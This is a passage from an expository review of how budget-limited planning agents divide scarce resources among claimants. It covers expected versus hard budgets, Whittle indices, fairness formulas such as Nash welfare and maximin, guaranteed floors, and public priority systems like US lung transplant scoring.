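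Boutilier and Lu prove that the resulting value function is concave for every claimant, state and number of steps, meaning that each extra unit of budget adds no more than the one before. This is because randomising between budget levels replaces the jumps in value with straight lines. The number of useful levels can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but most of them hardly matter. In a model of one shopper with 15 states and 50 steps, the exact solution took 1,055 seconds and used an average of 3,066 line segments per state. Removing nearly straight corners in all but the last five steps of the calculation reduced this to 29 seconds and 481 segments, with an error of at most 0.21 at a point where the true value was 58.77.

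Concavity makes the split among claimants easy to compute. The agent repeatedly gives money to whichever claimant would gain the most per unit spent by moving up to its next useful level, until the money runs out. If the last step costs more than what is left, the agent funds it with a probability that makes average spending equal the budget. Boutilier and Lu show that this greedy procedure finds the best split when the budget limits only average spending. That split isn't necessarily the best joint plan, because it is fixed at the start and can't adjust when one claimant needs less than expected and another needs more.

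### The best plan for the 80

In the running example, the greedy procedure goes down the table of benefits per unit, funding the clinic's first part for 20 and the depot's for 50. The school's first part comes next and costs 30, but only 10 is left, so the agent funds it with probability one third. The expected benefit is 24 + 50 + 8 = 82, the same as when money was divisible.

The agent never spends 80. Two times in three it spends 70 for a benefit of 74, and one time in three it spends 100 for a benefit of 98. The lottery comes purely from the arithmetic, not from the moral reasons for drawing lots.

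Under a hard budget, the agent cannot spend 100, so the most it can achieve is the 74 found earlier, which it gets by leaving out either the school or the clinic. The expected budget appears to be worth 8 more, but that gain depends on someone covering an overspend of 20 one time in three.

If the fund renews every month, the same claims recur and unspent money carries over, the agent can get the full 82 without overspending or drawing lots. It spends 70 in each of the first two months and 100 in the third. By then it has received and spent 240, and the total benefit is 74 + 74 + 98 = 246, or 82 a month. Many public bodies lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of the year. For an agent with lumpy claims, changing that rule could help more than a better planning method.

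### Keeping within a hard budget

With many independent claimants, some cost more than expected and others less, so the differences partly cancel out. If each of 100 clinics has a one-in-four chance of a leak that costs 40 to repair, the expected cost is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 173, or 17% of the expected cost. With 10,000 clinics, it falls to under 2%. But an agent with 100 clinics and exactly 1,000 to spend would be unable to pay for every repair nearly half the time.

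Boutilier and Lu measured this in a simulated advertising campaign with 1,000 customers and an average budget of 10 per customer. Spending averaged 10.012 each, but about a third of customers cost more than 10. The campaign as a whole exceeded its budget in 13 of 30 trials, once by 11.7%. They compared three ways of carrying out the plan, and the table shows the value each achieved.

| Total budget | Limit on average spending only | Remaining budget split again at each step | Separate limit for each customer |
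|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | 8,579 | 4,106 |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 11,019 | 4,429 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 15,658 | 5,270 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 17,942 | 6,329 |

Holding each customer to a separate limit lost at least half the value, because it removed the insurance that comes from sharing one budget across customers. Dividing the remaining money again at each step kept nearly all the value, and the campaign stayed within budget in all 100 trials.

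That result did not carry over to a much larger model built from a real advertiser's records. In that model, splitting the budget again at each step still prevented overspending but reduced value by about 12% at the tighter of two budgets and 10% at the looser one. De Nijs proves that replanning of this general kind can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, because each new plan does not account for the chance that a claimant will later fail to get the resources it is counting on. For instance, an agent may start a cheap first stage of work at the school and then find that the money for the second stage has gone to the depot.

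Another approach is to keep a reserve. De Nijs uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sum of independent quantities can stray from its average, to work out how much lower than the true budget the planned average spending must be. By this bound, the 100 clinics would need a budget of about 1,490 to keep the chance of running out to 5%. The bound is cautious, since 1,280 would be enough. De Nijs therefore loosens the planning limit step by step until the chance of overspending is close to the level the designer allows.

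To guarantee that it could repair every leak, the fund for the clinics would need 4,000, four times the expected cost. A guaranteed plan is also much harder to compute. Under an expected budget, one linear programme can cover every claimant, and it grows only moderately as their number rises. The guaranteed version needs yes-or-no variables for who holds which resources, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of those variables. De Nijs offers a faster method that hands out resources one step at a time to whichever claimant gains most, but it is not guaranteed to find the best allocation.

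Before choosing a method, the designer has to decide what would happen if the agent exceeded its budget. If it overspends a repair fund by 3%, someone may have to explain the overrun, and a small reserve could plausibly cover it. But a ward with 20 ventilators can't exceed its limit at all, because it has no machine for a 21st patient.

### A priority number for each claimant

Some budgets consist of a fixed number of identical slots, such as three repair crews or ten hospital beds. At each step, the agent chooses which *M* of *N* claimants get a slot. If claimants' conditions can change even without a slot, researchers call this a restless bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews more than 30 years of work on the problem.

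In the older version of the problem, the agent helps one claimant at a time, and the others don't change while they wait. John Gittins and a colleague showed that the best policy is to give each claimant a number based only on that claimant's own state and prospects, and always help the one with the highest number. Roofs and patients do change while they wait, which makes the problem far harder. There is probably no efficient method that finds the best policy in every case, even when there is no randomness.

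In 1988 Peter Whittle proposed a number for each claimant that works well anyway. He first relaxed the limit so that the number of claimants helped had to equal *M* only on average, which let him use a price to consider each claimant separately. *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces* (2026) describes the Whittle index as a critical price, at which helping a claimant now and waiting are equally good. Helping now is best at any lower price, and waiting is best at any higher one. The agent then respects the real limit by helping the *M* claimants with the highest indices.

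In a simplified two-month case, one crew can visit one building a month. The clinic's roof leaks, which does 6 units of harm each month until someone repairs it. The school's boiler still works, but without a service this month it will break down next month and do 15 units of harm.

| | Harm this month without a visit | Harm next month without a visit | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 6 | 6 | 12 |
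| School | 0 | 15 | 15 |

A visit now would prevent 12 units of harm at the clinic and 15 at the school, so the clinic visit is worth making at any price up to 12 and the school visit at any price up to 15. The crew therefore goes to the school first, preventing 15 units, and the clinic second, preventing 6, for a total of 21. An agent that went wherever things were worst today would start at the clinic and prevent only 12, because by the second month it would be too late for the school's boiler.

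The benefits per unit in the earlier table are the simplest case of such an index. Each is the price at which the clinic, the depot or the school would stop wanting money for its first part. Whittle added a way to account for the future in that price.

A claimant has an index only if it is indexable, meaning that raising the price can turn "help now" into "wait" in some states, but never the reverse. Without this property, a claimant might be worth helping at a price of 6 but not at 5, and no single number could describe its priority. Indexability is often hard to prove, and Niño-Mora notes that researchers have often assumed one of the necessary steps without proving it.

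Whittle also conjectured that his policy becomes as good as the best one as the numbers of claimants and slots grow in proportion. Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss later proved this for identical claimants under an extra condition and found counterexamples where the condition fails. The result doesn't apply to a fund with three claimants, but that problem is small enough to solve exactly.

### A building with 1,000 components

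Vora and colleagues tested separate planning on the upkeep of an administrative building. Each component's condition runs from 100 down to 0, where it fails, and stays hidden between inspections. Unlike the advertising model, theirs has a hard budget, because hidden conditions could otherwise lead the agent to overspend. The agent stops acting when too little money is left.

A 2023 study tested a planner on 20 components over 100 yearly steps. The planner simulated possible futures for each component to estimate how long it would last under different budgets, then split the budget to maximize the total of these estimates. The comparison policy imitated common practice by inspecting components every five years and replacing any with an estimated condition below 15. In one sample run with the same budget, a boiler lasted 80 years under the planner's policy and 39 under the comparison policy.

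One test isolated the effect of the budget split by running the same planner with two ways of dividing the money: its own split and a simpler one that gave each component a share proportional to its replacement cost divided by its expected life. The components lasted a combined 1,510 years out of a possible 2,000 under the planner's split, compared with 1,355 under the simpler one. Half the components lasted the full 100 years either way, 35% lasted longer under the planner's split, and 15% lasted longer under the simpler one.

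This method is too slow for a large building because it has to solve every component's problem many times. A single joint model of the 1,000 components in the 2024 study would have about 10²⁰⁰⁰ states. Vora and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how long each component would survive at different budgets, based on a few facts such as its costs and how fast it decays. They used these predictions to split a budget of 500,000 units among the components. They then worked out the best repair policy for each component as if its condition were visible, and trained a second model to decide only when to inspect.

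Without the precomputed repair policy, the agent learned to stay within the budget by never repairing anything. With the policy, it performed almost as well as a planner that could see every component's true condition, probably because inspections used little of the budget.

Using the predicted curves gave a combined survival time of 22,009.5 steps, 34% more than the 16,445.4 steps from shares based on replacement cost and expected life. The average was still only 22 steps per component, out of a possible 100. The calculation took just under six hours on a laptop, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of components.

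There are some reasons for caution. Both studies rely on each extra unit of budget adding less than the last, but the 2023 proof covers only components that decay at a fixed rate and whose condition is always visible. For other components, the evidence comes from simulations. The curves in the 2024 study are smooth, whereas each repair has a fixed cost. With an average share of 500 per component and replacement costs of up to 500, some components may have received too little for a repair, like the depot with 49. The 2024 team also trained the curve model on 800 of the 1,000 components it used to test the split, so the gain might be smaller in another building. The comparison split was a simple formula, and a manager who noticed which components were failing early would probably do better than that formula.

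### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory mostly concerns how close a fast policy can get to the best one as the number of claimants, *N*, grows. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (Narasimha and Gast, 2025) studies a method that plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. The claimants can all differ, as they do in most real funds. The paper proves that the average shortfall per claimant from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*N*. With 100 times as many claimants, the upper limit on that shortfall is ten times smaller.

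They also compared the method with a fixed priority order similar to Whittle's. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 50 claimants, the two did about equally well. On three problems built to defeat priority orders, the fixed order did poorly, and replanning did well when it looked at least four steps ahead. Looking only one step ahead gives exactly the fixed order. This seems to conflict with de Nijs's warning about replanning, but the proof assumes that a claimant's starting condition eventually stops mattering if the claimant is left alone. It also measures the average reward over an endless run, where temporary losses don't count. The proof therefore offers little assurance for a fund that closes in ten years or a patient who can't recover from a missed treatment.

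Priority orders have a more basic problem when the agent has several budgets. Suppose a repair at the school takes a lot of money and little of the engineers' time, while one at the depot takes little money and a lot of time. No fixed order is right, because the better choice depends on whether money or time is scarcer this month. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, don't use priorities. They first solve the relaxed problem to find the ideal share of claimants in each condition and receiving each kind of help. Their policy steers some claimants towards that pattern, and adjusts the help for those already close to it to stay within every budget. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, so 100 times as many claimants make it 100 times smaller. The proof requires all the claimants to follow the same model,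 so it suits a fleet of identical buses better than a clinic, a school and a depot.

Most of these methods also assume that the agent knows how each claimant's condition will change. *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) studies how much data the agent needs when it doesn't. *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2025) covers hidden conditions and more than two kinds of action. Its method learns the price as it runs, updating it more slowly than its estimates of each claimant's value.

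### One price for every claimant

All the methods that rely on a single price share the moral assumption that a unit of benefit counts the same no matter who receives it or how badly off they are. At a price of 0.8, for example, the clinic, the school and the depot must each produce at least 0.8 units of benefit for every unit of money.

This follows from maximising a simple sum, and the designer can change the sum. In preliminary tests, the 2024 method of Vora and colleagues also beat the simpler split when the goal was to maximise the shortest expected survival time. Even a modest change to the sum can greatly change the plan. Suppose the pupils are worse off than the others and the designer counts benefit to them one and a half times. The benefit from the school's first part then rises from 0.8 to 1.2 per unit. The expected-budget plan now funds both the clinic and the school for certain,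 and the depot's chance of funding falls from 100% to 60%.

The assumption can also break ties. Under the hard budget, the total benefit is 74 whether the agent leaves out the school or the clinic. But no price would lead the school and the depot to take their first parts while the clinic declined its own, because the clinic always gains more per unit. An agent that uses prices will therefore always choose the clinic over the school, even though nobody decided that it should.

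Reallocation raises the same issue over time. Boutilier and Lu see an advantage in letting the agent move money set aside for a customer who becomes unprofitable to a more promising one. An advertiser loses nothing by this, but a health fund that ran the same calculation would withdraw money from a patient when her need was greatest, because her condition had worsened so much that treatment now did less good.

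## How can fairness be built into the plan, and what does it cost?

A designer who does not want every unit of benefit to count equally can replace the sum of the claimants' benefits with another formula that combines them into a single score. The agent then looks for the plan with the highest score. Four such formulas are common in planning research, and each resembles a moral view.

### Four formulas

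In each formula, *uᵢ* is the benefit that claimant *i* can expect from the plan. Maximin scores a plan by its lowest benefit:

score = min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)

This is the Rawlsian criterion from the ventilator example, and it gives absolute priority to whoever gets least.

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash and rooted in his theory of bargaining, multiplies the benefits:

score = *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₙ

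If a plan's score is the product of all the claimants' benefits, a small percentage gain for one claimant roughly offsets the same percentage loss for another. A small gain to someone who has 10 therefore counts five times as much as the same gain to someone who has 50. Doubling all the benefit figures for the clinic would double the score of every plan and leave their ranking unchanged, which is useful when nobody is sure how a unit of health compares with a unit of schooling. The drawback is that if one claimant gets nothing, the score is zero however well the others do.

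Alpha-fairness has a setting, α, that controls how strongly the score favours those with less:

score = Σ *uᵢ*¹⁻ᵅ ÷ (1 − α), or Σ log *uᵢ* when α = 1

Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, note that in the α-fairness family, α = 0 gives the plain sum, α = 1 gives the same plans as Nash welfare, and very large values approach maximin. This family is closest to the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. At α = 2, a small gain to a person with 10 units counts 25 times as much as the same gain to a person with 50.

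The generalised Gini function sorts the benefits from lowest, *u*₍₁₎, to highest, *u*₍ₙ₎, and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

score = *w*₁*u*₍₁₎ + *w*₂*u*₍₂₎ + … + *wₙu*₍ₙ₎, where *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ ≥ … ≥ *wₙ* and the weights add up to 1

With equal weights, the function gives the average benefit, and with all the weight on the lowest benefit, it gives maximin. Each weight depends only on a claimant's rank, so the last-ranked claimant gets the same weight whether the gap to the next is tiny or huge. The function therefore suits egalitarian views, which concern how people fare relative to one another.

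Ju and colleagues compare some of these rules using two jobs that share one machine. Suppose the first job earns 3 for every hour on the machine and the second earns 1. Maximising the sum gives the first job all the time. Nash welfare gives each job half the time, so they earn an average of 1.5 and 0.5 an hour. Maximin gives the first job a quarter of the time and the second three quarters, so each earns 0.75. Total hourly earnings fall from 3 when the sum is maximised to 2 under Nash welfare and 1.5 under maximin.

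### The price on the budget of 80

The table shows the results of the formulas for the clinic, the school and the depot. The benefits are averages and the spending is expected spending, so the agent may fund a part of a claim with some probability. The table also includes a plan that guarantees every claimant a third of its claim.

| Aim | Expected spending: clinic, school, depot | Expected benefit | Total |
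|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 20, 10, 50 | 24, 8, 50 | 82 |
| At least a third of each claim | 20, 20, 40 | 24, 16, 40 | 80 |
| Nash welfare | 20, 30, 30 | 24, 24, 30 | 78 |
| Maximin | 22.7, 32.2, 25.1 | 25.1 each | 75.3 |

Most of the gain for the claimant who benefits least requires only a small loss in total benefit. Moving from the plan with the largest total to the Nash plan raises the lowest benefit from 8 to 24 and reduces the total by 4 units. Moving from there to the maximin plan raises the lowest benefit by only 1.1 more and reduces the total by another 2.7, because the clinic and the school have by then used up their most productive spending.

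With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the Gini function gives the value-maximising plan 20.3 and the equal plan 25.1, the highest score of any plan. But the Nash plan scores 25.0, so a small error in the benefit figures could reverse the order. With more equal weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the Nash plan scores highest. Alpha-fairness is less sensitive to the choice of parameter in this example, since every α from 1 to about 3.1 leads to the Nash plan.

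The choice of what to measure matters more here than the choice of formula. The table is about equalising gains, whereas the moral case for giving priority to the worst off is about how people fare overall. Suppose the patients start at 0, the pupils at 10 and the depot's users at 40, and the agent scores each group's final level. Leximin, a stricter form of maximin, raises the lowest level as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This gives the same division as meeting claims in order of need, which reduces total benefit by 21 units instead of 6.7.

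### Why the calculation changes

The usual methods for solving an MDP work backwards, adding today's reward to the best total that can follow. Ju and colleagues explain that this fails for a fairness score, because scoring each reward separately and adding the results does not give the score of the total. How much a payment to the school adds to the score depends on everything else the school can expect to receive.

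The agent can avoid the problem by using the visit frequencies in the linear programme. Each claimant's expected benefit is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so the agent can apply the fairness formula to these sums while keeping the same limits. For maximin, it adds one unknown, *z*, requires every claimant's benefit to be at least *z*, and makes *z* as large as possible. Standard software can also handle the other formulas efficiently, once the logarithm of the Nash product replaces the product itself.

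Claimants no longer all have to produce the same benefit per unit of money. In the equal plan, one more unit of benefit costs 2.5 units of money at the clinic, 2 at the school and 1 at the depot. The agent therefore acts as if a unit of benefit were worth 2.5 times as much at the clinic as at the depot. A designer would have had trouble guessing those weights in advance.

### When the claimants are identical

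A plan can sometimes be fair without reducing the total. Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* that when claimants are identical, a plan that maximises the total and ignores their labels also achieves the highest possible Gini score, whatever weights the score uses. A plan ignores labels if two claimants who swapped conditions would also swap their chances of getting help.

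The proof starts with any plan that has the largest total benefit. Suppose the plan gives one clinic an expected benefit of 30 and an identical clinic 20, perhaps because it always breaks ties in favour of the first. Swapping the two clinics' labels produces another possible plan, with benefits of 20 and 30 and the same total. Averaging the visit frequencies of the two plans gives each clinic 25. With more claimants, the proof averages over every possible relabelling.

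The averaged plan is feasible because the limits are linear, and its total is still the largest possible. No plan's Gini score can exceed its average benefit, because the largest weights fall on the lowest benefits. When all benefits are equal, the score equals the average. The averaged plan therefore has the highest possible score. Tu and colleagues extend the argument to alpha-fairness.

Conflict between total benefit and this kind of fairness must therefore come from differences among the claimants. If three clinics, each with the original clinic's claim and benefits, shared the 80, the largest total benefit would be 80, and the agent could reach it while giving each clinic 26.7. With the clinic, the school and the depot, equality lowers the total by 6.7 because the same money does different amounts of good at each. A designer who finds a large conflict can ask which differences cause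 it. Some may be good reasons for unequal treatment, while others, such as the cost of reaching a remote village, may not be.

The theorem applies only if the claimants have the same costs, the same chances of getting better or worse, and the same chance of starting in each condition. Two buses of the same model don't qualify if the agent already knows that one is older. When the theorem applies, it also makes planning easier, because the agent only needs to know how many claimants are in each condition. For 100 machines with three possible conditions, that means 5,151 cases instead of about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

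Tu and colleagues tested policies for replacing identical machines that wear out. The table shows Gini scores for five machines in two cases. The weight halves with each rank, and no score can exceed 20. In the first case, running costs rise steeply with age. In the second, replacing a machine always costs more than running even the oldest one for another step.

| Policy | Steeply rising costs | Expensive replacement |
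|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Learned policy, trained on several fleet sizes | 13.28 | 15.86 |
| Whittle index | 12.47 | 15.86 |
| Equal turns | 11.87 | 14.64 |
| Random | 8.95 | 11.98 |
| Oldest first | 10.01 | 9.25 |

Dividing a resource equally can leave everyone with less. Two fair-sounding rules for choosing which machines to replace, equal turns and oldest first, scored lower than the Whittle index, which aims only at the total. Equal turns replaces machines that don't need replacing. Oldest first keeps paying for new machines, so when replacement is expensive it does even worse than choosing at random.

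### Equal prospects and equal results

The theorem makes claimants' expected results equal, but their actual results can still differ. A plan is fair in expectation if claimants have equal prospects before any random events occur, and fair in outcome if their results are equal afterwards. Suppose a repair crew can visit one of two identical schools each month for two months.

| Policy | Expected visits | Lowest expected number | Average of the lowest actual number |
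|---|---|---|---|
| First school both months | 2 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin toss for both months | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A new toss each month | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tu and colleagues take each claimant's average first and then apply the Gini function, so the last three policies all count as perfectly fair. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) instead scores each possible history and then averages the scores, so only alternating is perfectly fair by its definition.

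Actual benefits can differ greatly from expected benefits in the running example. If each part needs full funding, the plan with equal expected benefits always funds the first parts of the clinic and the school, but funds the depot's first part only about half the time, so the depot gets either 50 or nothing. If the draws are independent, the lowest benefit any claimant actually gets averages about 12, less than half of each claimant's expected benefit of 25.1.

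An agent that scored actual results would choose differently. The three first parts cost 100 together, so it could save the first month's 80 and then fund all three in each of the next four months. The lowest benefit would average 19.2 a month, and the total benefit would average 78.4. If the agent could not save and had to keep within a hard budget, at least one claimant would get nothing each month. Maximin and Nash welfare would score every monthly plan zero, so neither could help it choose.

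When there is only one kidney to allocate, an equal chance of getting it may be the most anyone can offer. A fund that allocates money to the same claimants every month can usually do better by evening out what they actually receive over time, but it has no incentive to do this if its designer scores only expected outcomes.

### Guaranteed minimums

A designer can keep total benefit as the quantity to maximise and add a floor, meaning a guaranteed minimum allocation. In the running example, the value-maximising plan gives the school only 10 units. A floor of one third of its claim raises this to 20. The extra 10 units would each have produced 1.0 of benefit at the depot but produce 0.8 at the school, so the floor reduces total benefit by 2 units.

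Raising the floor to 40% of each claim uses the whole budget and gives the same plan as the proportional rule, with a total of 78.4. A 50% floor would need 100, which is more than the budget, so no plan could meet it. When a floor can't be met, the agent needs a further instruction about whose guarantee to break.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment*, add floors to the linear programme for an agent that runs indefinitely. Their example is a server that earns a different rate from each client and would always run the best-paying client's jobs first. They require each state *s*, such as one in which a low-paying client has few jobs waiting, to occur at least a fraction ρ(*s*) of the time:

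Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ ρ(*s*)

Here *x*(*s*, *a*) is the long-run share of time in which the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*. In a test with three states, the best policy without floors earned a reward of 0.526 per step and spent 47.4%, 43.5% and 9.1% of its time in the first, second and third states. Ghalme and colleagues then set floors of between 10% and 30% for the third state. Their method met each floor, but the reward fell as the floor rose, a loss they call the "price of fairness".

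A floor is easier to explain to claimants than a value of α, but it can guarantee less than it seems to. When parts need full funding, the depot's guaranteed 33 buys nothing unless the agent adds to it, saves it or uses it as a stake in a lottery. If the amounts in the earlier table are treated as expected spending, the plan gives the depot an 80% chance of funding and the school a two-in-three chance. Anyone who wants to guarantee a working boiler has to define the floor as a working boiler rather than a sum of money.

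### Saving for claimants who have not yet arrived

All these plans assume that the agent knows who will apply. Hassanzadeh, Kreačić and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Fair Resource Allocation under a Markov Decision Process Framework*, study a supplier whose customers make requests over time and can't wait. The supplier wants to maximise Nash welfare over the whole period. If it knew every request in advance and each customer's benefit equalled the amount received, the best division would be the constrained equal awards rule. Their algorithm, SAFFE, applies that rule to forecasts:

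1. Add each claimant's present request to the requests it is likely to make later.
2. Divide the remaining budget among these totals so that awards are as equal as possible, counting what each claimant has already received.
3. Pay now the fraction of each award that belongs to the present request, and keep the rest.
4. Repeat when new requests arrive.

Suppose the clinic asks for 40 and the school for 60 this month, and the depot has an even chance of asking for 100 next month. The depot's expected request is 50, so SAFFE gives the clinic and the school 26.7 each and reserves 26.7. If the depot asks, this is the division an agent with perfect foresight would have chosen. If it doesn't, the reserve goes unspent, although the clinic and the school could have used it.

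A second version, SAFFE-D, reserves less when forecasts are uncertain. It subtracts λ times the standard deviation from each expected request. The standard deviation here is 50, so with λ = 0.6 the depot's request counts as 20. The agent reserves 20 and gives the others 30 each. In one simulated comparison, Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured how far each claimant's total award was from what an agent with perfect foresight would have given.

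| Method | Budget used | Average deviation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFFE | 95.8% | 11% | 69% |
| SAFFE-D, fixed λ | 97.9% | 9% | 65% |
| SAFFE-D, λ falling over time | 99.5% | 5% | 45% |

They also used sales records from ten stores to simulate a warehouse that could meet half of expected demand. When every store made a request every day, SAFFE-D matched perfect foresight. When they removed requests at random to make arrivals sparser, SAFFE-D deviated from it by 6% on average and 17% at most, compared with 17% and 37% for SAFFE.

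These are good results for stores, which return daily and have long sales records. The discount is harder to defend for rare emergencies. If a village has a one-in-ten chance of a flood that would require 100, its expected request is 10, with a standard deviation of 30. If λ is one third or more, the agent reserves nothing for the village. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also assume that claimants request only what they need.

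### Remembering who went without

An agent that gives claimants turns has to remember who has already had one. Alamdari and colleagues argue that fairness over time generally depends on the history of awards, so the agent's state has to include a memory of them. In one of their examples, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. One schedule sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then the same amount to the second for two months. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Under the first schedule, the second country waits two months for its first dose, even though the totals are equal.

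A designer has to decide how and when to assess fairness. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish between assessing it at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, and at chosen events, such as every millionth dose.

In the running example, the agent only needs to remember whether it left out the clinic or the school last month. With a hard budget, whole parts and no saving, it funds the depot and one of those two each month, for a total benefit of 74. If it always chooses the clinic, after a year the clinic has received 288 units of benefit and the school none. If it alternates, each receives 144. The yearly total is 888 in both cases.

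Larger memories are harder to learn from. Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shop that bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers, who are not always at the counter. Their method, FairQCM, learns from each experience and also from what would have followed if past awards had been different. It achieved higher Nash welfare than agents that learned only from what had happened. In a lending simulation, it came closer than the alternatives to giving two groups equal numbers of loans, while still earning the bank its required 10% profit.

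Running totals also keep growing. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades. At each step, the agent multiplies the old total by a factor γ below 1 and adds the new benefit:

*Zₜ* = γ*Zₜ*₋₁ + *uₜ*

An award loses half its weight in about seven steps when γ = 0.9 and about 69 when γ = 0.99. The total cannot exceed the largest possible benefit in one step divided by 1 − γ, so the memory stays the same size however long the agent runs.

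Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten claimants competing for two items at each step. Two of the claimants always gained a lot from an item. An agent that remembered full totals learned to share fairly in runs of up to 500 steps. In runs of 10,000 steps, it did no better than an agent with no memory, while agents with fading memories still learned. This is good evidence that ever-growing totals make learning difficult, but forgetting may not be the only remedy. Alamdari and colleagues also tried storing only how far each claimant's total was above the lowest total, a gap that stays small as long as the agent shares fairly.

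Whether an agent should give older allocations less weight is also a moral question. Kumar and Yeoh imagine that Alice is the only claimant for ten steps and then Bob joins. An agent that counts every past step equally may give Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. Discounting older steps shortens that period. But suppose the school had been asking all along and the agent had refused it. With γ = 0.9 and monthly decisions, a loss from a year ago would count for only 28% of its original weight. If the school's claim is absolute in Wintein and Heilmann's sense, the debt should not shrink just because it is old. The agent's records should therefore distinguish claimants who were absent from those it refused.

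### Adding fairness to an existing agent

Many agents already have a trained estimate of how much each action will benefit each claimant in the long run, known as a Q-value. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, adjust these values at the moment of decision, without retraining. The method, GIFF, first calculates how much the fairness score would rise if one claimant's past total grew by the Q-value of an action. It then compares that rise with the average rise from giving the same resource to other claimants. The adjusted value is

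(1 − β) × Q-value + β × (fairness gain + δ × correction)

where β sets the importance of fairness. The correction is the difference between the two rises, multiplied by how much better the action is than the claimant's worst option.

Suppose the clinic has received 40 so far and the school 10, and a crew's visit would be worth 12 to the clinic and 10 to the school. If the fairness score is the sum of logarithms, a visit to the clinic raises it by 0.26 and a visit to the school raises it by 0.69. The crew goes to the school only if β is above 0.82 without the correction, or above 0.59 with the correction at δ = 0.1.

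Kumar and Yeoh tested the method on a simulation of 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan. As they raised β, the number of trips became steadily more even across drivers. An older method designed for taxis eventually made the differences larger than they were with no adjustment.

Kumar and Yeoh also tested the method on records from homelessness services, with the agent assigning households to four kinds of help. They grouped households by each of 38 characteristics in turn and compared the groups' average predicted risk of becoming homeless again. For 90% of the characteristics, the method could reduce the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, by 60%. This does not show that the worst-off group gained that much, because inequality also falls when a better-off group does worse. They therefore also report the change in the predicted number of returns to homelessness as a ratio, where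 1.05 means a 5% rise.

In Kumar and Yeoh's last test, four agents compete for one job over 100 steps, and each handover uses up a step. If one agent keeps the job throughout, the total is 100. If the agents hand it over constantly, they share equally, but the total is only 50. The best fair schedule has few handovers and gives each agent 24, for a total of 96. Kumar and Yeoh tried different values of β and δ and found settings that came close to this schedule, even though the method was not given the length of the run. Equal sharing can reduce the total by 4% or by half, depending on how often the job changes hands.

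## What have public priority systems shown?

Public agencies were rationing by formula long before AI agents were, and their mistakes are well documented. Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, argues that AI researchers should study how societies have set the aims of such systems over time. Those aims differ between fields, often for practical reasons. A donated lung stays usable for only hours, so transplant staff need a ranked list immediately. A health service can spend months deciding whether to buy a drug, because one decision covers every patient. A homelessness office offers several kinds of help, so it must decide which kind suits each household as well as who comes first.

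### Points for organs

About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). When an organ becomes available, a national computer system lists possible recipients in order of priority. The organisation that recovered the organ offers it to the first patient's hospital, then to the next patient's hospital if the first declines.

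Older US transplant rules sorted patients into a few broad classes, which were easy to exploit. Until 2002, a liver patient in intensive care ranked above a similar patient on an ordinary ward, so a hospital could move a patient up the list by admitting her to intensive care. The University of Illinois paid $2 million in 2003 to settle a case alleging that its hospital had done this. In 2002, the US switched to a score based on blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate. The economist Jason Snyder later found that intensive care use among liver candidates fell most in areas where several transplant centres had competed for the same organs.

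The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US organ policy, went further in March 2023. It replaced the remaining classes for lungs with a single score out of 100, a method called continuous distribution. A small difference between patients now makes only a small difference in points, whereas a patient just inside a class boundary used to always outrank one just outside it. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and their May 2026 replacements.

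| Factor | Points from 2023 | Points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years with a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, immune system or height that makes a match rare | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Several principles from the debate over medical rationing have numerical weights here. Sickest first, which Persad and colleagues reject as flawed, has the same weight as expected survival after the transplant. Past donors get a small reward for reciprocity. Biological traits count because some patients can use very few of the available lungs. Candidates with blood type O, for example, get the most points for blood type, and those with type AB get none.

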